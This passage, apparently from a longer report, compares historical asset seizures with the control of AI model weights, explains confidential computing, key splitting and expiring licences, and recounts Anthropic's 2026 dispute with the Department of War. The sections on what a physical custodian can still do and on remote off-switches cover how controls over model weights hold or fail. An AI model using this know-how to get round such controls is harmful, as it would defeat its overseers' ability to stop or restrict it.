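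The airlines could therefore fly the aircraft, but mostly within Russia and to friendly countries, and doing so somewhat reduced the aircraft's value. An airliner with undocumented parts is hard to sell or lease again because Western buyers want an unbroken maintenance history. The Russian aviation agency seems to have understood this, because on 4 March it put the technical records under special control. More than 200 Airbus and Boeing aircraft were still in Russia in November 2026, according to *Pourquoi la Russie refuse de rendre plus de 200 Airbus et Boeing* (Yehaiten, 2026), so the predictions of a rapid collapse were wrong.

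### Who paid for the aircraft

The lessors claimed on their insurance, but the insurers disputed whether they had lost the aircraft. The claims covered 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines, insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the Commercial Court's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). AerCap claimed for 116 of the aircraft.

The insurers who covered war risks relied on *Moore v Evans* (1918), in which a firm of jewellers had sent pearls to dealers in Frankfurt and Brussels shortly before the First World War and couldn't get them back. The House of Lords held that the pearls weren't lost, because as far as anyone knew they were safe and the firm would recover them eventually. Mr Justice Butcher asked whether, on the balance of probabilities, the lessors' loss of possession of their aircraft was permanent. He decided that it became permanent on 10 March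 2022. Before then a quick end to the war had seemed possible, and a few airlines with Turkish connections were still returning aircraft. By that date a quick end and further returns were both unlikely, and Russia had a formal export ban.

The parties also disagreed about the cause of the loss. The "all risks" insurers would pay if the airlines had chosen to keep the aircraft, and the war-risk insurers would pay if the government had forced them to. AerCap blamed the airlines, at least partly because its war cover was capped at $1.2 billion. Butcher held that the export ban caused the loss. He also treated the "recommendation" of 5 March as a government restraint, since everyone in Russian aviation would have understood it as an order. If a government controls AI companies by informal pressure, a court may likewise consider what the companies understood, and not only what the message was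 called.

Brick Court Chambers' *Judgment in US$1bn Russian Aircraft insurance litigation* (2025) puts AerCap's award at over $1 billion before interest. The insurers calculated that AerCap paid $1,868 for a year of $100 million of this cover, while a policy written specifically against failure to repossess would have cost about $900,000.

AerCap had already obtained $1.3 billion from six settlements with Russian airlines and an insurer in 2023, and DAE had obtained $119 million from one. Some of these settlements transferred title to the aircraft. The Russian side probably paid with public money, because the government had set aside about 300 billion roubles to buy out foreign lessors. An airline with clean title can fly an aircraft abroad without fearing that it will be seized, so title was worth buying even for a holder that already had the aircraft. The judge rejected the insurers' argument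 that an owner who can still sell an aircraft hasn't lost it.

AerCap put its losses after the settlements at $2.05 billion, which implies about $3.35 billion before them. Its war cover was limited to $1.2 billion, which left it about $850 million short, not counting deposits and other sums it had kept. It may still recover some of this, because the airlines had also insured the aircraft. Stewarts, another law firm, explains that "cut-through" clauses in those policies were meant to let lessors claim directly from the reinsurers in London. The court set a trial of these claims for autumn 2026, and Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* reports that the reinsurers would argue that Russian law prevents such direct claims.

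Insurers have also been suing one another. Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid lessors after the 2025 judgment, tried to recover around $340 million from the underwriters of the airlines' war-risk policies. A London judge dismissed their claims on 13 May 2026 (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). The two insurers can still try to recover the money by taking over the lessors' rights against those underwriters. For now, the loss falls mainly on London's insurers, the Russian side and AerCap, in proportions that depend on the reinsurance trial.

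The comparison works well for a seized data centre, because chips, like aircraft, can be used by only one party at a time and need spare parts. It fails for the weights stored there. A developer with another copy still has its model, so a policy against "physical loss" would probably cover the servers but not the file. The developer also couldn't wait for the holder to take the model to a friendlier country and have it seized there, because a copy can cross a border unnoticed, whereas an airliner has a serial number and appears on radar.

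### Russia's reserves at Euroclear

Most of the Russian central bank's frozen money is at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that settles trades in shares and bonds and keeps records of who owns them. Before the war the bank held mainly government bonds through Euroclear. Many have since matured, and Euroclear has received the repayments in cash.

The central bank still owns the remaining bonds. Money on deposit belongs to the institution that holds it, so Euroclear owns the cash and owes the bank the same amount, which is a very large debt. EU sanctions prohibit transactions that manage the bank's reserves, so the bank can't sell, move, pledge or spend them, and Euroclear can't repay the bank. In Hohfeld's terms, the bank has lost the power to transfer its assets and its claim to repayment is suspended, but ownership of those assets hasn't passed to anyone else.

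Euroclear invests the cash, mostly by depositing it at central banks, and earned about €6.9 billion from it in 2024. Its terms don't require it to pay interest on these balances, so the EU concluded that the profits don't belong to Russia. Since 2024 the EU has taken nearly all of the profits left after Belgian tax. The money first went mainly to weapons for Ukraine and now mostly repays loans of about $50 billion that the G7 countries made to Ukraine. Russia considers this theft. The EU's argument has some force, because a depositor with no right to interest doesn't lose anything it was owed when someone else takes the interest. But the depositor would normally have been free to withdraw the money and invest it elsewhere.

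Using the principal was much more controversial. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed that Euroclear lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally have kept its claim against Euroclear. Belgium objected that a peace agreement or a court ruling might require Euroclear to pay Russia when the cash was already in Ukraine. The sum was more than a quarter of Belgium's annual economic output, and the Belgian government wanted unlimited guarantees.

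On 12 December EU governments prohibited transfers of the assets back to Russia for as long as the emergency lasted, using a treaty clause that required only a qualified majority. Until then the freeze had expired every six months unless all 27 governments renewed it, so Hungary alone could have ended it. A week later EU leaders set aside the plan to use the cash and agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets for Ukraine. They reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay it.

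Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow the same month for about €200 billion, and the court awarded the full amount in May 2026. In June, Euroclear sued in Belgium to block the award, according to The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026). It lost an appeal against the award in July, and Kommersant's *Суд в Москве отклонил жалобу Euroclear на взыскание €200 млрд* (2026) reports that another Moscow court rejected a further complaint in October. Euroclear refuses to pay, according to Colliander's *Euroclear förlorar i rysk domstol* (2026).

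A Moscow judgment can't change an entry in Euroclear's books in Brussels, so the danger is mainly that Russia can enforce it elsewhere. Euroclear has some €16 billion of its clients' assets in Russia, as well as assets in countries whose courts might recognise the judgment. The EU responded on 23 July 2026 with a rule that lets European courts forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС* (2026). It is unclear how much such an order would deter a central bank whose money in Europe is already frozen, unless a court could take damages out of that money.

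In September the central bank challenged the EU regulation that prevents it from collecting the award, as the state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In November it asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters for evidence that Euroclear had helped shape the July rule. Its lawyers called the rule "tailor-made", according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). The bank's request to a court in the holder's own country suggests that its victories in Moscow had done little to help it collect the money.

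The owner of a hosted model can lose access to it, much as a central bank can lose access to a frozen balance. A foreign ministry that pays a cloud company to customise a model and run it may own the customised version under its contract. But if the company's government orders the company to close the account, the ministry can't use the model unless it has kept a copy and has chips to run it on. A central bank has no such fallback for a €200 billion deposit at Euroclear, because the deposit consists entirely of Euroclear's obligation to pay.

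### Abadan and Suez

In 1951 Iran nationalised the assets of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, whose majority shareholder was the British government. The assets included the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The company's British staff left by early October. Iranian engineers kept part of the refinery running for domestic customers, but Iran had almost no tankers for exports. The big Western oil companies, which controlled most of the world's tankers and filling stations, refused to handle Iranian oil, and Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anyone who bought it.

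These lawsuits had mixed results. In 1952 the British forced the *Rose Mary*, a tanker carrying Iranian oil, into Aden, where a colonial court awarded the cargo to the company. Courts in Italy and Japan refused to do the same. But by then most buyers had stayed away, and other producers had replaced the missing oil. Iranian production fell from about 240 million barrels in 1950 to about 10 million in 1952.

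Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the Iranian government in August 1953. Under a settlement the following year, Iran kept title to the oilfields and the refinery, while a consortium of Western companies took operational control and sold the oil. The parties had almost exchanged positions. BP received a 40 percent share of the consortium.

Egypt had an easier asset to operate. When President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, the British and French governments expected traffic to fail without the company's foreign pilots, most of whom walked out in mid-September. Egypt kept ships moving with its own pilots and newly recruited foreigners. It also didn't have to transport a product to buyers, because its customers came to the canal, and their alternative was to sail around Africa.

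Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. Egypt blocked the canal by sinking ships in it, and American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw. The canal reopened in 1957 under Egyptian management. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds. The company's title had failed to protect its hold on the canal, but it still protected the assets outside Egypt, which Nasser could not seize. The company used those assets to become an investment firm.

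A stolen model can be useful without being sold, unlike Abadan's oil. A government that wants one for its own intelligence service doesn't need tankers or foreign customers. The canal was the only good route for ships between Europe and Asia, but somebody who is refused access to one model can often use another that is nearly as good. A developer that loses a site can also offer exactly the same product from another, if it has chips there, which neither of the old companies could do.

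### What decided the outcomes

The holder did best where it could run the asset with its own people and didn't need the owner's friends.

| | Aircraft | Reserves | Abadan | Suez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the holder operate it? | Yes | Yes, it only had to keep the books | In part | Yes |
| What did it need from outsiders? | Parts and places to land | Very little | Tankers and buyers | Replacement pilots |
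| Where were the decisive records? | Bermuda and Ireland, until Russia made its own | Brussels, with the holder | None could settle the matter | None needed to run the canal |
| How did the owner's side retaliate? | Arrests abroad, on top of sanctions | Lawsuits and threats to assets in Russia | Boycott, then a coup | Invasion |
| Result so far | Russia keeps most; insurers and Russian buyers pay | Still frozen | Iran keeps title, foreigners operate | Egypt keeps the canal and pays |

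These four cases suggest what to look for when a government or landlord takes a data centre with a model inside. They can't establish a general rule, because there are only four and war and great-power politics affected all of them.

Operating skill matters, but owners tend to overestimate how much of it is theirs alone. Britain and France made this mistake about the Suez Canal, and many Western commentators made it about Russian aviation. A government that managed to run a seized model would find training the next version much harder, just as Russia can fly Airbus and Boeing aircraft but can't build them.

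Outside supplies limit how long and how widely the holder can use what it has. If suppliers boycotted a seized data centre, its computing capacity would shrink as chips failed, but the model's weights would not degrade. A model that needs ten racks of chips would run as well on the last ten working racks as on the first ten, and the holder could move the weights to another building if those racks failed too.

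The location of the record-keeper matters most when the asset is itself a record. Euroclear doesn't have to guard a vault, because its own entry determines what the central bank can do with its money. An aircraft register gives less control, because an aircraft can fly however it is registered. Russia could therefore replace Bermuda's entries with its own, although foreign airports may still rely on Bermuda's. Model weights have no public register, and a model would run without one. The closest equivalent to a record-keeper is the party that keeps the decryption keys, if there is one, because a holder can do little with a copy that nobody can decrypt, much as the central bank can do little with a frozen balance.

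Retaliation can make a holder return the asset or pay for it, but only if the owner's side has something the holder wants. Sri Lanka released an aircraft because it needed Russian oil and gas. Russia has less leverage over the EU, although Euroclear's assets in Russia give it some. Belgium took the risk of retaliation seriously enough to oppose using the cash. A developer whose weights a foreign government has seized can withhold future models, and its own government can withhold chips. Neither threat undoes the seizure, because even a holder that gives in may keep a copy of the weights, unlike an airline that returns an aircraft.

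## Encrypted weights: custody without usable access

A government that seizes a data centre can keep the copy of the weights stored there, but the copy is useful only if the government can read it. The customs service in the timber example encrypted its disks for this reason, but disk encryption stops protecting the weights once the model starts, because the chips need them in readable form. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes methods of computing on encrypted data as still too immature for large models. The weights must therefore be readable somewhere in the landlord's building, and whoever administers an ordinary server can read its memory. Confidential computing keeps the readable copy in a part of the hardware that the administrator can't access.

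### From a locked file to a running model

Suppose the developer wants to send the customs service a new model that neither the service nor the landlord can copy. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and the guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe much the same six-step procedure.

1. Encryption at rest: the developer encrypts the weights before sending them and puts the key in a key management service, a program that releases keys only on stated conditions. The landlord stores the encrypted file like any other.
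2. A protected region: the landlord starts a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware hides from the operating system and its administrators. The hardware also disables the debugging tools that engineers use to inspect a running program.
3. Measurement: as the software loads, the machine computes a hash of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program.
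4. Remote attestation: the verifier, a program acting for the developer, sends a random number. The hardware returns a report with that number, the hash and the security settings, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
5. Key release: the verifier compares the report with a list of approved values. If everything matches, the key service sends the key in a form that only this protected region can open.
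6. Decryption: the program decrypts the weights inside the protected region and starts answering requests.

The landlord has handled the encrypted file, the machine and the network cable without seeing the weights. Encryption turns the landlord's promise not to copy the model, which the developer could otherwise enforce only in court, into a technical restriction.

The approved program can read the weights and could send them out, which would defeat the restriction. Checking its hash confirms that it is the approved program but doesn't establish that it is safe. The customs service, in turn, worries that a program written by the developer might send cargo declarations abroad. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code and using a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and checks that the results are identical. Without this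 check, whoever builds the program could add code the others can't see.

The location of the key service also affects who can control the keys. Running it with the cloud company that hosts the model is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could rewrite the key policy and decrypt the weights. A developer can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine. In NVIDIA's procedure, however, the developer loads its keys into a service on the customer's premises and attaches a policy to them. If the customer's staff administer that service, the developer may find it hard to withdraw a key later.

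### Chips, speed and customers

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on its last three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The technology originally let a tenant protect a virtual machine or a software container from the landlord's administrators, who ran the rest of the server. On 21 October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, for AI developers that rent whole servers from other companies (Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026)). In this mode the tenant runs all the software, and NVIDIA specifies that the tenant's own administrators remain trusted. It would suit a developer in Anthropic's position at Colossus 1, where the landlord sells a competing model, but it does not protect against a dishonest employee of the developer.

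Encryption slows the chips down, by an amount that depends mostly on the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured the slowdown on NVIDIA's older H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on one server with encryption on and off. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance.

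| Work | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| Answering requests, B200, well-configured software | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, B200, unmodified software | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

The difference between the two middle rows comes from how the main processor sends work to the GPU. Each instruction travels over an encrypted channel and takes about 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In a simplified test program, one step of writing text needed about 181 instructions and took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When Asad and Grunseid bundled these instructions into one, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

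Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they also published the high ones. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for capacity, so losing even 3 percent of it would cost Anthropic about $93 million a month.

Several developers now offer their models this way. At a Dell conference in 2026, NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers on customers' own premises, with confidential computing protecting the weights. SpaceX's AI business, which is Anthropic's landlord in Memphis, plans to offer its models on the same terms, which would place its own weights in other companies' custody. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI, Mistral and others also promised on-premises models through Dell, and that Anthropic was not on the list. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells an encrypted service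 in which Intel checks the attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*. Most of this evidence comes from vendors, so it is better evidence of what customers can buy than of how many rely on it.

A customer gets more privacy from such an arrangement than from a hosted model. In NVIDIA's reference design, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights but never sees the customer's inputs or the model's answers. The developer therefore can't notice misuse. If a police force used the model for forbidden surveillance, the developer couldn't see it, just as it couldn't if the force had downloaded open weights.

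### What the holder of the hardware can still do

Someone with physical custody of the machines has advantages over a remote intruder. He can open them, take as long as he likes, use laboratory equipment and practise on identical machines, all without anyone outside the building necessarily finding out. He may also learn something from side channels, unintended signals such as a chip's timing or power use.

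NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels from the threats its confidential virtual machines protect against, along with flaws in the program that runs the model and dishonest administrators of the key service. The machines do protect against people who misuse ordinary access, including the hosting provider's system administrators. That covers most of the people who might steal weights from a rented server, but not a state that has seized the building and has good engineers.

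Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that, for models dangerous enough to attract such a state, the research organisation RAND recommends protected regions that do resist physical attack. Outsiders cannot easily judge how far NVIDIA's chips fall short of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the system is proprietary and lacks public specifications, so its workings had to be reconstructed from scattered sources. An owner would be prudent to assume that encryption delays a capable state for an unknown length of time.

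The custodian also keeps its crude veto. NVIDIA acknowledges that the operator can still switch off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the protected region.

### Dividing a key

A single key holder can be bribed, threatened or careless. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to avoid relying on one person, called secret sharing. It divides a key into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover the key and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

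Suppose the developer, the licensing ministry and a court are to hold one share each, and any two of them should be able to unlock a model. The key is the number 7. (A real key is a number with dozens of digits.) A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11,

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The key is the line's value at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

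- the developer gets f(1) = 10;
- the ministry gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2;
- the court gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

If the developer and the ministry cooperate, they subtract their shares to find the slope, which is 2 − 10 = −8, or 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from the developer's share gives the key, 10 − 3 = 7. The ministry and the court would find the slope from 5 − 2 = 3, then go back two steps from the ministry's share to get 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. The developer and the court are two steps apart, so they halve the difference between their shares, 5 − 10 = −5. Modulo 11, −5 equals 6, and half of 6 gives the slope, 3.

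From its share alone, the developer can work out only that the key plus the slope equals 10 modulo 11. The key could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 4 with a slope of 6. Every possible key has exactly one slope that fits, so the developer learns nothing about the key. For larger groups, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial curve of degree *k* − 1, which *k* points determine.

The same scheme determines who can block. If *b* of the *n* shareholders refuse, the remaining *n* − *b* fail when they number fewer than *k*, so blocking takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

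| Scheme | Shares needed to unlock | Shares needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The number of shares needed to unlock the model and the number needed to block it always add up to *n* + 1, so each additional approval required for unlocking reduces the number needed to block by one. In the 2-of-3 example, the ministry has no veto because the developer and the court can go ahead without it. Its lawyers might instead ask for a 3-of-4 scheme in which the ministry holds two shares and the developer and the court hold one each. The ministry could then block alone, but would still need one of the others to unlock the model. Negotiations over shares therefore also determine who has a veto, much as they do when states agree on dual keys for nuclear weapons.

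Divided keys have practical weaknesses. If too many holders lose their shares of the key, nobody can read the encrypted copy again. Whoever reassembles the key could also keep it, unless this happens inside a protected region. A more basic problem is that the key protects only the encrypted copy. It restrains the customs service, but a developer that still has the original, unencrypted weights can run them whatever the ministry and the court decide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two remedies. The developer can destroy the original after encrypting it, or train the model inside a protected region so that even the owner never has direct access.

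### Permissions that run out

If the ministry withdraws the customs service's licence and the shareholders agree to withhold the key, a model that is already running will keep running. The program fetched the key and decrypted the weights when it started, and it doesn't need the key again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of especially risky models keep the key service offline except when the weights need decrypting. Owners couldn't do this if a running model depended on the service.

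Being able to withhold a key is therefore a blocking power. Withholding it has no effect until the model next has to load, but faults will eventually force a reload. At the rate of interruptions that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, a rack of 72 chips would have one about every 29 days. This estimate is rough, because Meta was training a model on different chips and a fault may not force a reload. But a holder running many copies would probably lose them one at a time over months.

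To stop a running model sooner, the owner needs a permission that expires. The approved program can require a newly signed permission every hour and shut down if it doesn't receive one. The holder can't remove this requirement, because the holder can't alter the program inside the protected region, and an altered copy would fail attestation at the next start. The program also needs a clock that the holder can't set back.

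Several proposals would build expiry into the chips themselves, so that it applied to any model running on them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a licence unlocks a set amount of computing and the chip then shuts down or slows until its operator gets another. Because the licence counts operations rather than time, it also avoids the problem of the clock. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that requiring such a licence for all use of a chip would in effect create a remote off-switch. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving that switch to governments or an international body as a "pause button", and cites a modest precedent in Intel's sale of processor features that customers activate later.

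These are designs for future hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of security blocks across each chip to make them hard to bypass, but concedes that new chips take years to design and longer to displace old ones. It leaves two ideas for future work: licences that cover only particular weights, and licences that need several parties' approval. *Resourced Authority* (2026) takes up the second, suggesting that a group of representatives could share the key that signs the licences. A chip would then stop unless enough of them agreed to renew its licence.

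The length of a permission determines how quickly a refusal takes effect and how much disruption the system can survive. If a machine renews a seven-day permission every day, it can lose contact for six days without stopping, but a refusal also takes at least six days to stop it. With an hourly permission, the owner can stop a stolen model the same afternoon, but a short network failure would also stop every legitimate user's model. A thief can't prevent this by disconnecting the machine, because the permission still expires. For the same reason, a hospital could lose the use of its model if the office that signs its permissions went bankrupt.

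### Who gains from the lock

The key holder gains most because it can refuse each new start and, if permissions expire, stop a running model remotely. It may also get some operational control, because it can release the key only to a program with particular filters and standing instructions built in. The customs service would still decide which containers to submit, but it couldn't remove a filter or fine-tune the weights unless the key holder approved a program that allowed it. The key holder doesn't have to be the owner. NVIDIA treats the authority that releases keys as a separate role, and a developer that gives this role to someone else gives up much of its control over the delivered copy.

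Attestation gives the chip maker some control over who can decrypt the weights, though it has little reason to use it. Verifiers accept a report because the manufacturer's signature backs it, and some send the evidence to a service run by NVIDIA or Intel for checking, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. The manufacturer could revoke a machine's certificates to make it fail attestation, which would prevent the next start. It could also sign for a counterfeit chip and trick a key service into sending that chip a key. Either act would damage confidence in all the company's chips if it became known, but a government might order one anyway. The US government is best placed to do so because NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American.

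Adding manufacturers doesn't divide this power the way splitting a key into shares does. When Apple began running its Private Cloud Compute, a service that protects users' data, on Google's servers in 2026, it combined hardware protections from NVIDIA, Intel and Google (InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026)). If every layer must pass verification, any of the three companies can block a start. But a counterfeit GPU with a genuine NVIDIA signature might receive readable data from an uncompromised Intel processor, so a failure at one company could be enough to expose the data.

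Encryption prevents the landlord from reading, copying or selling the model, which matters a great deal if the landlord is a competitor. But neither the key holder nor the chip maker can make the landlord keep the machines on.

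## Operational control: who directs the running model

The landlord keeps the machines on, and whoever has operational control tells the model what to do. The customs officers in the timber example do this by rewriting the system prompt, but there are several ways to direct a running model, and a different party can control each one. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) took a dispute over who should direct Claude to two federal courts.

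### Seven levers

Who holds a lever usually depends on where the model runs.

| Lever | What its holder decides | Hosted model | Copy on the customer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the model should do, in general and on each request | Customer, within the developer's rules | Customer |
| Tools and permissions | Which databases and programs the model can use, and which actions need a person's approval | Mostly the customer | Customer |
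| Fine-tuning | Lasting changes to the weights | Developer, which may sell a limited form of it | Customer, if it can read the weights |
| Safety filters | Which requests and answers to block | Developer | Customer |
| Choice of version | Which model answers, and when to retire an old one | Customer chooses from the developer's current list | Customer chooses from what it has received |
| Logs | Who can see what users asked and what the model did | Whoever runs the serving software | Customer |
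| User accounts | Who may use the model | Developer admits the customer, which admits its staff | Customer |

Tools are programs that the model can call, for instance to search a database or send an email. They let it carry out a long task while nobody watches, whereas a model without tools only produces text that a person has to act on. Whoever grants the model permission to use tools therefore decides how much harm a bad answer can do.

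The developer and the customer share operational control of a hosted model. The developer sets the limits, and the customer directs the work within them. If the officers ask a hosted model to read private letters found in a container, the developer's filter may block the request, but the officers still direct the model's work on the day's thousand requests about timber. A customer with its own copy has nearly full operational control, unless the copy runs inside a protected region where the key holder has fixed the filters so that the customer can't change them.

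### Directing and approving

Some people give orders and others only agree to them. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen separated the two in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), which asked why large organisations survive even though their managers risk mostly other people's money. They divided a decision into four steps:

1. initiation, proposing what to do;
2. ratification, choosing which proposals to carry out;
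3. implementation, carrying them out;
4. monitoring, measuring how well the people responsible did and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen call proposing and carrying out a decision "decision management", and approving and monitoring it "decision control". They argue that large organisations survive by giving these to different people. For example, a manager proposes and builds a factory, while a board approves the plan and later checks the results. A shopkeeper who owns the whole business can do all four, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

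Operational control consists mostly of decision management, which means proposing decisions and carrying them out. A veto is the power to refuse to ratify a decision, so someone who has only a veto must wait for other people's proposals.

AI agents complicate this scheme because a model can propose actions as well as carry them out. Suppose the customs model selects 400 containers a day and an officer has to approve each one. At a minute per container, the review would take six hours and forty minutes. An officer with other duties will soon approve the list without reading it, and the model will then make the decisions that the officer officially approves.

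### Claude inside the department

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, describes what each party could do with Claude Gov.

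Anthropic supplies a model to the department or to one of its main contractors, and its role in the deployment ends there. It cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model or see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. The department and outside cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

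Anthropic's remaining restriction was its usage policy, which the department's suppliers had accepted. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called it "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

These findings come largely from declarations by Anthropic's own witnesses, but the government did not contest them, and it backed away from its earlier claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models.

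| Step | Customs service | Claude in the department |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | An officer suggests checking more timber | Department staff and contractors choose the tasks |
| Ratification | The head of inspections agrees | The department decides, but Anthropic's contract rules out two kinds of use |
| Implementation | Officers rewrite the prompt and the model picks containers | Claude does the work on systems that Anthropic can't reach |
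| Monitoring | An auditor compares the picks with what officers found | The department checks the results; Anthropic sees nothing |

Anthropic could switch off its hosted commercial models, as it did with two of them in June 2026, but it could not switch off the department's copies. If the department had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic might never have found out.

### The demand for all lawful uses

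In autumn 2025 the department was discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

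On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it.

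Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its contractors. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. Lin pointed out in the court order that Hegseth was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

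Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer later conceded that Hegseth had no authority to impose so broad a ban, according to *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Parloff's (2026) live account of the July hearing.

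The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Yet on the morning of 4 March he was still sending Amodei contract language, commenting, "I think we are very close here".

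Hegseth's accusation was partly right. Anthropic had a veto over two kinds of use, though only on paper. It didn't propose, carry out or monitor military decisions, and its policy was set in advance and applied equally to every operation. The proposed phone call is the best evidence for the department. The call would have loosened a prohibition that otherwise had no exceptions, but it would also have let a company executive approve or reject a particular operation while it was under way.

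### Two courts and two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. It won one case and lost the other.

Lin suspended the first designation in March and set it aside in August. The law behind it concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic for its opinions. She did not decide who should set the limits on military AI.

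The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

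The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which governed this case, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

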